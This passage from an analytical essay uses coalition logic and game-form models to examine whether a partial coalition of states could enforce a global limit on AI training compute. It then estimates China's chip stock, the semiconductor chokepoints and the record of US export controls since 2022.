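Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a sixth condition, which requires that there is a smallest set the empty coalition can force. Equivalently, whenever all players together can force a set, they can force some single outcome in it. Goranko and colleagues call effectivity functions that meet all six conditions truly playable, and prove that these are exactly the ones that come from game forms. Kroupa and Teheux later showed that the corrected theorem also follows from an earlier result of Peleg's.

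The correction changes nothing when the number of outcomes is finite, because the sixth condition then follows from the other five. It doesn't affect the axioms of Coalition Logic either. The size of a training run could in principle be any whole number, but there are only two outcomes if we ask just whether a run exceeds a limit, so the original theorem holds there.

In the infinite case, an analyst can also restore the link to a game form by adding one more player, who decides whatever the others leave open. Modellers often use such a player to represent chance.

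### Four kinds of power over one question

A coalition's power over a statement p depends on whether it can force p and, separately, whether it can force not-p. Wang uses these two abilities to sort coalitions into four classes. The last column lists the classes that the remaining players, acting together, could fall into.

| Can force p | Can force not-p | Wang's name | Example | Everyone else |
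|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full control | A dictator, whatever p is | Full inability |
| Yes | No | Positive determination | One of several monitors who can each trigger a shutdown (p: a shutdown occurs) | Positive determination or full inability |
| No | Yes | Adverse determination | A member of a board that needs unanimity (p: the motion passes) | Adverse determination or full inability |
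| No | No | Full inability | One player in matching pennies (p: the coins match) | Any of the four |

The last column follows from the proof that a coalition and those outside it cannot force opposite results. If one monitor can trigger a shutdown, the others cannot guarantee that no shutdown occurs, though they may also be able to trigger one.

An earlier account, *A Logic of Inability* (2026), treated inability as the absence of ability. Wang objects that this groups very different coalitions together. A board member with a veto and an employee with no vote are both unable to pass a motion, but only the board member can block it.

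A player who can't force either result alone may still matter a great deal. Suppose three people decide by majority vote. None of them can pass or defeat a motion alone, so each has full inability. But any two of them can do both, so a voter who joins one other gives the pair full control.

Wang distinguishes such voters from dummy players, whose presence never changes what a coalition can force. In the earlier shared-gate example, only the households without a key are dummies.

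If a coalition cannot force a limit on training compute, it doesn't follow that outsiders can break the limit whatever the coalition does. The result may depend on how the two sides' moves combine, as in matching pennies, where neither player can force a win. A sceptic therefore needs separate arguments to show that the coalition cannot force the limit and that outsiders can force a way around it.

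Wang also proves that if a coalition falls in the same class for a narrow set of outcomes and for a wider set that contains it, it falls in that class for every set in between. Suppose a coalition can neither guarantee nor prevent a world without runs above 10^24 FLOP, and can neither guarantee nor prevent one without runs above 10^26. Then it can neither guarantee nor prevent one without runs above 10^25. If it could guarantee the 10^25 limit, it could also guarantee the looser 10^26 limit, and if it could ensure that some run exceeds 10^25, that run would also exceed 10^24. Either would contradict the assumption. An analyst can therefore sometimes settle a range of thresholds by checking its two ends.

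### What the theory leaves out

Preferences are missing by design: [C]p would be no less true if every member of C hated p.

The basic theory also leaves out what players know. Someone at a locked safe could open it with the right sequence of turns, so under alpha-effectivity they can force that outcome even if they don't know the combination. Ågotnes and Alechina study versions of the logic with extra symbols for what each player knows, what a group would know if its members pooled their information, and what is common knowledge among them. These symbols can express, for example, that a group can ensure a result only if its members' pooled knowledge includes a certain fact. Similarly, a coalition enforcing a compute limit might be able to stop any training run it found, but fail to find some of them.

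[C]p covers only the state that immediately follows the players' next moves, but a limit on training compute has to hold for years while players build, buy and hide things. Later logics add formulas for what a coalition can maintain or eventually achieve.

Coalition logic also doesn't measure the effort or risk a move involves. A phone call and a naval blockade count equally as ways to force an outcome, if both are among the moves available to the group.

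Finally, "can force" requires certainty. If chance is one of the players, a coalition has to succeed even with the worst possible luck, so an inspectorate that catches 99 violators out of 100 does not force compliance. Kroupa and Teheux soften the yes-or-no answer by giving each outcome a score between 0 and 1. A coalition's power is then the best score it can guarantee:

E(C, f) = max over C's joint moves of (min over the others' joint moves of f(outcome))

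If the scoring rule f scored outcomes by how long a limit lasted, a coalition that could not guarantee a permanent limit might still guarantee one that lasted several years. But the measure still counts only the worst case, so the inspectorate's 99 successes don't raise its score.

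## A worked model of a training-compute limit

Coalition logic requires a list of players and their moves before it can be used to determine who can force an outcome. The four-player model below is an original illustration. It leaves out most of what makes the real case hard, but readers can check each result by hand and see which assumption it depends on.

### The players and their moves

| Player | Stands for | Choices |
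|---|---|---|
| U | The state whose companies design the chips | Attempt a large run or refrain; supply designs or deny them |
| F | The states with the chip factories | Supply chips or deny them |
| C | A rival power | Attempt a large run or refrain |
| R | The rest of the world | Attempt a large run or refrain |

A large run is a training run that uses more compute than the limit allows. F trains no models, and C exports no chips. If U or F denies chips, it denies them to everyone, including U's own developers. All four players move at the same time, without seeing what the others do.

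U makes two binary choices, so it has four possible moves. The other three players have two each, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. L is the outcome in which no run exceeds the limit, and a breach is any outcome in which at least one run does.

### Version 1: every run needs new chips

Suppose nobody has enough working chips in stock. A large run then succeeds only if someone attempts it while both U and F supply. Let r mean that a player attempts a run, and s that a player supplies:

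breach = s_U and s_F and (r_U or r_C or r_R)

U and F both supply in eight of the 32 combinations. Nobody attempts a run in one of those eight, so seven combinations end in a breach.

U can force L by withholding its designs, and F can force L by halting production. Neither needs the consent of anyone else, including C.

C can force neither L nor a breach. If C refrains, U or R may still carry out a run, and if C attempts a run, U or F may deny it the chips. The same is true of R. Even C and R together can't force L, because U might train on chips from F. Only a coalition that contains both U and F can force a breach, with U supplying designs and attempting a run while F makes the chips.

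This version is the best case for a partial coalition, because one state that controls a chokepoint can impose the limit on the whole world. But it leaves out the millions of AI chips already in data centres.

### Version 2: U and C already hold enough chips

Now suppose U and C each own enough chips for a large run, while R still has to buy new ones:

breach = r_U or r_C or (r_R and s_U and s_F)

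L holds only if U and C both refrain, which they do in eight of the 32 combinations. In one of those eight, R runs on chips that U and F have supplied, so L holds in only seven. When every run needed new chips, L held in 25.

U and C can together force L if both refrain from running and U withholds its designs so that R can't get chips. Any coalition without U fails because U may run on its own stock, and any coalition without C fails for the same reason. {U, C} is therefore the smallest coalition that can force L. Either can also block L alone by running.

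F and R can do neither, separately or together, because F has no control over the chips that U and C already own, and R can't run unless U supplies designs. F alone could force L when every run needed new chips, but it is now a dummy player in Wang's sense.

The table sorts all 16 coalitions into Wang's four classes. In this model, a coalition has positive determination if it can force L but not a breach, and adverse determination if it can force a breach but not L.

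| Coalition | Every run needs new chips | U and C hold enough chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; R | Full inability | Full inability |
| F; F and R | Positive determination | Full inability |
| C; C and R | Full inability | Adverse determination |
| C and F; C, F and R | Positive determination | Adverse determination |
| U; U and R | Positive determination | Adverse determination |
| U and F; U, F and R | Full control | Adverse determination |
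| U and C; U, C and R | Positive determination | Full control |
| U, C and F; all four | Full control | Full control |

With existing stocks, U can no longer force L alone, and C gains a veto. Each player has the same moves in both columns. C can attempt a run in either one, but the attempt succeeds without help from U and F only in the second.

### When the factories can do without U's designs

In Version 2, U can cut off R only because F's factories can't make the chips without U's designs. Suppose F finds another source of designs:

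breach = r_U or r_C or (r_R and s_F)

U and C can no longer force L, because F may supply chips to R and R may run. If F joins U and C and denies chips to R, the three can force L again.

R could join instead of F. If U, C and R all refrain, nobody is left to attempt a run, and it doesn't matter what F sells. So the smallest coalitions that can force L are {U, C, F} and {U, C, R}. In practice, at least some of R will usually stay out, because R stands for every other country. If 20 countries could each buy enough chips for a large run, U and C would need either all 20 or the factory states to join.

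Only two coalitions change class. U and C together fall from full control to adverse determination. F and R together rise from full inability to adverse determination. They can now block the limit because F can supply the compute and R can run the training, regardless of what U and C do.

### Who sees whose move

Everyone in the model moves at once, but real states watch each other and react. In the versions so far, this makes no difference to who can force L. Each player has one move that helps L most, whatever the others do, and one that harms it most. U helps most by refraining and denying, and harms most by running and supplying. If a coalition could secure L after seeing the outsiders' moves, it could secure L against their most harmful moves by making its own most helpful ones. Those same moves would also work against anything less harmful, so the coalition can make them without seeing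 what the outsiders do.

That changes once players can hide and search. Suppose C has two secret sites and can place a large run at either, while U can disable one site in time to stop the run. If they choose at the same time, neither can force the result, as in matching pennies. U can stop the run if it learns which site C has chosen, and C can use the other site if it learns which one U will disable.

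In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) add the order of moves to the logic's formulas. They prove that under any fixed order, either a coalition can force an outcome or the remaining players can force its opposite. They also prove that a coalition never loses power when its members move later. For the properties their logic can express, moving later is equivalent to knowing the strategies of everyone who moved earlier, so learning C's strategy through a spy gives the same power as moving after C.

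The knowledge has to reach the member who can use it. Newman and colleagues show that a coalition's power depends on which outsiders each member can respond to. If R's intelligence service finds the site but U has to choose before hearing about it, the coalition gains nothing from the discovery.

The model is not a reason for a coalition to wait, because it assumes that U can respond to C's choice before the run finishes, however long U takes. A real run continues while officials argue about the evidence, so a late response may have no effect. Once preferences matter, a state may also gain by committing itself publicly before its rival acts.

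### Version 3: stocks that wear out

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) sets out a logic, ATL, that describes what coalitions can do over many rounds. In each round, the players' moves together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next move based on everything that has happened so far.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next p | A can make p true after one round; this is [A]p in coalition logic |
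| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always p | A can keep p true from now on |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually p | A can make sure that p is true at some point |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p until q | A can make sure that q comes true, and keep p true until then |

One example in the paper is a railway crossing. A train may ask to enter, and a controller may grant, deny or delay the request. The controller can keep the train out forever by refusing every request, but can't make it enter, because the train doesn't have to ask. A chip supplier has the same kind of power over a customer who has no chips.

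To add time to the compute model, suppose the chips that U and C own will last three more rounds. If U and F both supply in a round, every player gets new chips, which also last three rounds. L is now true in a round if nobody completes a large run in that round.

| Goal | Smallest coalitions that can force it |
|---|---|
| L in every round | {U, C} |
| L in every round from the fourth on | {U} and {F} |

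U alone can't keep L true in every round, because C may run in the first. But if U refrains from running and withholds its designs in every round, C's old chips are useless after the third round and no one can replace them. F can achieve the same result by refusing to produce chips, since U's stock wears out too. Once the old chips are gone, every run needs new ones, as in the earlier case.

"Eventually and for good" is therefore a much weaker promise than "always". It allows C to train above the limit for three rounds, and the resulting models remain usable after the chips wear out. If even one such model would be a disaster, a coalition that can promise L only from the fourth round on has failed. The promise may still be very useful if the danger comes from repeated runs, each larger than the last.

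The second promise can also hold when U can't give a date for it. Suppose C's chips wear out through use, so that C can make exactly one more large run, whenever it likes. If U refrains and denies forever, there is at most one breach in every possible future, and L eventually holds for good. But U can't guarantee L from then on until C has used its run, and C may wait indefinitely.

ATL allows only one time word after each coalition, so it can't express "⟨⟨U⟩⟩ eventually always L". Its closest formula is

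⟨⟨U⟩⟩ eventually ⟨⟨U⟩⟩ always L

which means that U can reach a point from which it can keep L true. This is true if C's chips wear out after three rounds and false if C can save one run forever. A larger logic in the same paper, ATL*, allows both time words under one coalition symbol, and its formula is true in both cases. The extra freedom is expensive. Alur and colleagues show that the time needed to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the size of the game and the length of the formula. Checking ATL* can take doubly exponential time.

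C might also use the waiting time to build its own supply of chips. Suppose C can open its own factory, with its own designs, after the tenth round. U alone can then prevent large runs for only seven rounds, from the fourth to the tenth, rather than for good. After that, it needs C's consent again. How long U could enforce a limit alone in practice therefore depends mostly on how long real chips last and how soon a rival could replace them.

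### Two ways to model denial

So far, C and R have always been free to attempt a run, and denial has made the attempt fail. A modeller could instead remove the move, so that a player without chips cannot attempt a run. Both approaches appear in an example by Alur and colleagues. In the original version, one computer process can change a value only after another process has changed a different value. In a variant, the first process can always try, but the attempt has no effect unless the other value has already changed or is changing at the same moment.

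*A minimal coalition logic* criticises the habit of treating every action as an attempt. If actions are attempts, such as two people both trying to sit on the same chair, every combination of actions is available, and the idea of an unavailable action becomes trivial. It's also unclear what happens when both people try, so the model may no longer have a single outcome for each combination of moves.

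Describing actions as attempts works better for chips than for chairs, because a buyer can place an order and be refused, which is a definite result. The difficulty returns if F has one batch left and both C and R order it. The modeller then has to add a rule about who gets the batch, such as letting F choose.

Removing moves within a round causes a more serious problem, because whether R can run would depend on what U and F do at the same moment. This violates independence of agents, the assumption that separate coalitions can always carry out their moves together. *A minimal coalition logic* drops this assumption and counts a move as available if at least one combination of moves that includes it can happen.

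In the version where every run needs new chips, that definition makes R's run available, because the run can happen when U and F both supply. Whenever it happens, the result is a breach, so R counts as able to ensure a breach. But U can still ensure L by denying. U and R can therefore ensure opposite outcomes, which the standard theory rules out. In this looser logic, "R can ensure a breach" means only that R has a move that leads to a breach if it happens at all. Someone who read it as "whatever U does" would conclude that R had a veto, when R depends completely on U and F.

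The problem disappears if denying a player a move in one round makes that move unavailable to them in the next. Each player's available moves then depend on the current state, not on what others do at the same moment. ATL works this way, and it fits chip sales well, since refusing an order this year limits what the buyer can train next year.

*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that grant actions to players or revoke them. A revocation has no effect on a player whom it would leave with no action. In the compute model, revoking "run" from C and R would leave both with only "refrain", and U alone could then force L even if C had a warehouse full of chips. Checking what follows from a given set of changes is fairly easy. Deciding whether some set of changes, up to a fixed size, would achieve a goal is NP-complete, so no known method solves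 every large case quickly.

However, no player in the game carries out the revocation. An analysis that begins by revoking C's ability to run assumes that somebody can take that ability away, which is the point in dispute. If one state is supposed to disarm another, the model should include its sanctions or sabotage as moves, along with the other state's possible responses.

### What denial leaves open to others

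Coalitions that can force the same outcome may differ in what else their moves prevent, and a list of what each can force doesn't show this. When every run needs new chips, U can force L alone, and so can U, C and R together. Acting alone, U has to stop the whole chip supply, including chips for hospitals and weather forecasts. The three together can force L by refraining while U keeps supplying designs, so F can still make chips for other work.

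*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) illustrates this loss of information with two robots at a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or leave the decision to the junior one. In a second scenario, the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates, whatever the junior one does. The robots can guarantee the same outcomes in both scenarios, although the junior robot only ever gets to decide in the first.

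Chen and colleagues therefore also record the exact set of outcomes that each move leaves possible, which they call an actual power. They point to a related logic that has formulas for a coalition guaranteeing one thing while leaving outsiders able to bring about others. A coalition that wants both a compute limit and a working chip trade needs a guarantee of that kind. In the model, giving that guarantee takes a larger coalition than U alone.

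### Whose compliance is enough

Some members of a treaty may ignore their duties under it. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) studies rules that remain effective when this happens. It notes that penalties, the usual remedy, may be hard to impose across national borders, and that violations may be hard to detect. It calls a coalition sufficient if the rule achieves its goal whenever all the coalition's members comply, whatever the others do, and necessary if the rule can't achieve its goal unless they all comply.

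The example is a conference where four people share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn, and the goal is for everyone to repeatedly get all they need. Two of the four need the printer, and either could keep it forever, so both must comply. At least one of the other two must also comply, because otherwise those two could hold both scanners forever.

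The compute model has the same structure when U and C own enough chips and F can produce without U's designs. U and C are both necessary, along with either F or R.

Whether a coalition can force an outcome depends on all the moves open to it. Whether its compliance is sufficient depends on what the rule tells it to do. Compare a rule that only forbids large runs with one that also requires U and F to deny chips:

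| Situation | Sufficient if the rule only forbids large runs | Sufficient if U and F must also deny chips |
|---|---|---|
| Every run needs new chips | {U, C, R} | {U} or {F} |
| U and C hold enough chips | {U, C, R} | {U, C} |
| U and C hold enough chips, and F needs no designs from U | {U, C, R} | {U, C, F} or {U, C, R} |

In all three situations, a rule that only forbids large training runs needs everyone who might train to comply. U could keep every promise under such a rule and still sell R the designs for the chips that R uses to break it. A treaty that relies on chokepoints must therefore impose duties on suppliers as well as developers.

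Ågotnes and colleagues also ask how many players can defect before a rule fails. If every run needs new chips and the rule includes denial, any single player can defect without causing a breach, because either U or F can still deny chips if the other defects. If U and C hold enough chips, the rule fails if either defects but holds even if both F and R do, so knowing which players defect is more informative than knowing how many.

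Extra compliance can also defeat some goals. In the conference example, suppose someone wants it to remain possible that a particular person never gets a turn. This remains possible if only that person follows the rule, but not if enough others follow it too. Extra compliance can't defeat L, because L forbids something in every possible future and further compliance only removes possible futures. But a coalition may also want R to be able to buy chips for ordinary work. In the model, R can't buy them if either U or F complies.

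## How much computing power would stay outside a coalition

In the four-player model, the result depended on whether the rival power already owned enough chips for a large training run, and China owns far more than enough.

### Where the chips are

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the October 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI bases these estimates on customs records and adds the chips that China makes for itself.

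Other measures put China's share at 5% or 15%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned 5% at the end of 2025, or about 8% including chips smuggled past US export rules. The 15% is China's share of the computing power in the clusters Epoch AI knew of in May 2025, which contain only some of the world's chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in such data as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems.

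Countries other than the United States and China have the remaining 18%. If that share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would hold about 3.6 million, more than China does. A pact between the United States and China would not cover those chips, except where the US government could control them through the American cloud companies that own them.

Other countries also plan to build much more. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes planned sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. By a very rough estimate, one campus in Abu Dhabi could hold 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, as many as suppliers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

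### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the size of China's compute stock an unanswered question and tries to estimate it in two ways, by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working back from the compute its models would need.

China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the best recent figure. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the
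source for that figure, estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 of them, roughly a third of the total. Legal imports and domestic production account for about 1.2 million more. The 90% range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million, even if the 1.2 million figure is exactly right.

The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and estimates Huawei's share of domestic output at about 80%. At that share, all Chinese designers together would add about 1.1 million, taking the stock to around three million before any imports. The calculations below use two million, so if anything they understate the computing power outside the coalition.

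Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the total at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A coalition could quickly cut off access to these chips if it included the cloud companies or the countries where the data centres are.

### Who controls each chokepoint

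The maker of a leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, as well as a design, a factory and lithography machines. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans compares China with the leaders. In the table, "7 nm" and "5 nm" name generations of chipmaking, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Stage | Main holders | How far China has got |
|---|---|---|
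| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (United States) | Huawei's newest chip has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100 and will probably stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, the main Chinese factory company, mass-produces 7 nm chips and probably can't get past 5 nm this decade |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | China imports older machines; its own advanced ones are unlikely before 2030 |
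| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started production, about two generations behind |

Design is the weakest of these chokepoints. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese designers now supply more than half of their home market, although Nvidia still leads in chips for the largest training runs. TSMC's hold on fabrication is much stronger than Nvidia's hold on design.

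ASML can't sell China its most advanced machines, but older ones, which use deep ultraviolet light, have continued to reach Chinese factories. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with this older technology. The think tank IFP argued in October 2025 that the best long-term way to preserve the American lead was to stop China from expanding its chipmaking, above all by banning all exports of the better deep ultraviolet machines.

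Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, after which China will have only the HBM it can make or smuggle.

### What Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. For 2026, its estimate was 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of the estimate, that share reaches only 6%. McGuire gives similar figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, with 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027.

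Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which works well for some parts of running a model but makes the chip worse at other tasks. The rest depend on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's memory makers expand enormously and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

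These percentages show that denial has succeeded in keeping China behind, but they still represent a lot of computing power. One percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 is about a million H100-equivalents. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 come to about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

### How few chips a large run needs

At 10^15 operations per second and 40% use, as before, one H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a 10^26 FLOP run of that length takes about 29,000 H100s.

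| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Percentage of two million | Runs possible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.0145% | 6,900 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.145% | 690 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 1.45% | 69 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 14.5% | 6 |
| 10^28 | 2.9 million | 145% | None |

China could therefore reach any limit now in law or under serious discussion with about 1.5% of its chips or less. The size of its chip stock would become a real obstacle only somewhere between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. A coalition could plausibly keep China from training runs of 10^28 FLOP for a while by denying it chips, but it is too late to enforce a limit of 10^26 that way.

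A developer would not need to put all of China's two million chips to work on one model, which would be difficult because they belong to many companies and sit in many buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which ones were operating. They used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were inside.

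Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet if all its chips could work on one model at 40% utilization, it would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or 80 days at the bottom of the range. Colossus 2 would take less than three days. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

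A better objection is that Chinese chips have worked poorly for training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

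Poor software would make a large run need more chips or more time, but enough chips would still be available outside the coalition. If it halved utilization to 20%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 58,000 H100-equivalents, still under 3% of the stock, and Horinger would need 71 days. A developer also wouldn't have to use Huawei's chips. The smuggled chips are mostly Nvidia's, and at 40% utilization their 660,000 H100-equivalents are enough for 22 runs of this size at once.

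### Waiting for the chips to wear out

The MIRI team expects the chips outside its coalition to fail or become obsolete. Suppose that China received no new chips from anywhere, including its own factories, and lost a fifth of its stock each year. After t years it would have 2,000,000 × 0.8^t. This falls below 29,000 when

t = ln(2,000,000 / 29,000) / ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 19 years

The wait is 29 years for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 40 years for 10^24 FLOP. Doubling the starting stock would add only three years, so an error in that figure matters far less than an error in the rate of loss. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the wait is 40 years if 10% of the chips fail each year, 12 years if 30% fail, and 6 years if 50% fail.

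Losses might not follow a steady percentage. If every chip failed at six years old, China's entire stock would be gone in six years, which would help the coalition a great deal. The version of the four-player model in which chips last exactly three rounds uses this kind of assumption.

IFP reports that developers have used earlier generations of AI chips for frontier training for roughly four years. But those developers could switch to better chips. A country that couldn't buy newer chips would have a strong reason to keep using its old ones for longer. Even as its stock shrank, it could still train more capable models each year, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

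The calculation's least realistic assumption is that lost chips are not replaced. If new chips arrive at a steady rate, the stock settles where yearly losses equal yearly supply. With a fifth of the stock lost each year, that is five times the annual supply. If Huawei makes a million H100-equivalents a year from 2028 using only Chinese memory, China's stock will head towards five million, more than double what it had at the end of 2025. To bring the stock below 29,000 in the long run, the coalition would have to hold China's total supply to fewer than 5,800 H100-equivalents a year, less than 1% of what Huawei is making in 2026.

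In the model, one chokepoint state could wait for its rival's chips to fail and then enforce the limit alone. Denying China imports therefore isn't enough to make that possible. China would also have to stop making chips, either by agreement or because someone forced its factories to close.

### Why shares matter more for delay

A compute limit fails if one developer gathers enough chips for one training run, but a lead in AI depends on all the other work chips are used for. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than they affect any single training run. A Chinese developer that uses 29,000 chips for a large run has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. Parrack expects this to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers in parallel and put more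 AI to work across its economy.

A country's share of AI compute shows roughly how many years behind it is. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If every country's stock grew at that pace, a country with a ninth of America's chips would reach America's present total in about 2.3 years.

The lag in actual models can be much shorter, because a country that is behind can concentrate its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which the United States has five times China's compute but China is only three to six months behind. In that scenario, China holds 15% of the world's compute and puts two thirds of it into one national project, while American chips remain divided among rival companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a Chinese national network, launched in 2022, that is meant to share computing power across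 the country. Such a network suits many separate jobs better than one large training run, but it could free a site like Horinger for training by moving its other work elsewhere.

A fixed share also becomes less protective as the world's stock of chips grows. At the end of 2025, a coalition with 99.9% of the world's chips would have left outsiders 20,000 H100-equivalents, too few to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. After another year of 2.6-fold growth, the same share would leave them 52,000, which is enough.

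## What chip export controls have achieved without universal support

The United States and a few allies have denied China advanced AI chips since 2022. China never agreed, and many countries that trade in chips never joined, so the controls are the closest thing to a real test of a partial coalition. They test only part of what a compute limit would require, because the members have kept training larger models themselves.

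### Four years of rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China, and officials refused it by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade.

US law also covers many chips made abroad, because their makers use American designs or tools. It gave the US less control over chipmaking equipment, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron could have sold China substitutes for the American machines it could no longer buy. The US government therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, and in early 2023 both agreed to restrict some of their own exports.

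| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Wider chip controls, which caught the slower versions Nvidia had designed for China |
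| December 2024 | United States | New controls on high-bandwidth memory, more tools and more foreign-made products |
| January 2025 | United States | Worldwide chip licensing, dropped in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | United States | Licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China; eased in July |
| January 2026 | United States | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| November 2026 | United States | Licences for data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

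Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking tools still don't match the American ones. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that in November 2026 US senators were considering a proposal to compel both countries to adopt the American restrictions, which would be unnecessary if they had already done so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most ambitious version of the controls and lasted the shortest time. It would have required exporters to get licences for advanced chips worldwide, and for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the framework, which it had never enforced.

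### The H200 sales that hardly happened

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security partly reversed its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions: total shipments to China could not exceed half of those to US users, sellers had to document who would use the chips, and the chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

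Some researchers estimated that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s this way, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories would make that year. An H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the policy could have increased China's stock at the end of 2025, two million H100-equivalents, by nearly half.

Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of US export controls told Congress of "minimal exports" so far. The main obstacle was Chinese regulators, who approved imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August,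 and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. On November 17, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China.

For much of 2026, the United States was willing to allow more computing power into China than China would accept. This makes it harder to judge what export controls have achieved, because part of China's shortage now results from its own decisions.

### Smuggling

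Epoch AI combined two calculations of the flow of smuggled computing power into China to estimate the total that had arrived by the end of 2025.

The first estimate counts chips at the point where they leave legal trade. Epoch AI listed the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The scaling affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumed that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

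For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives the published median of 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute, and the 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

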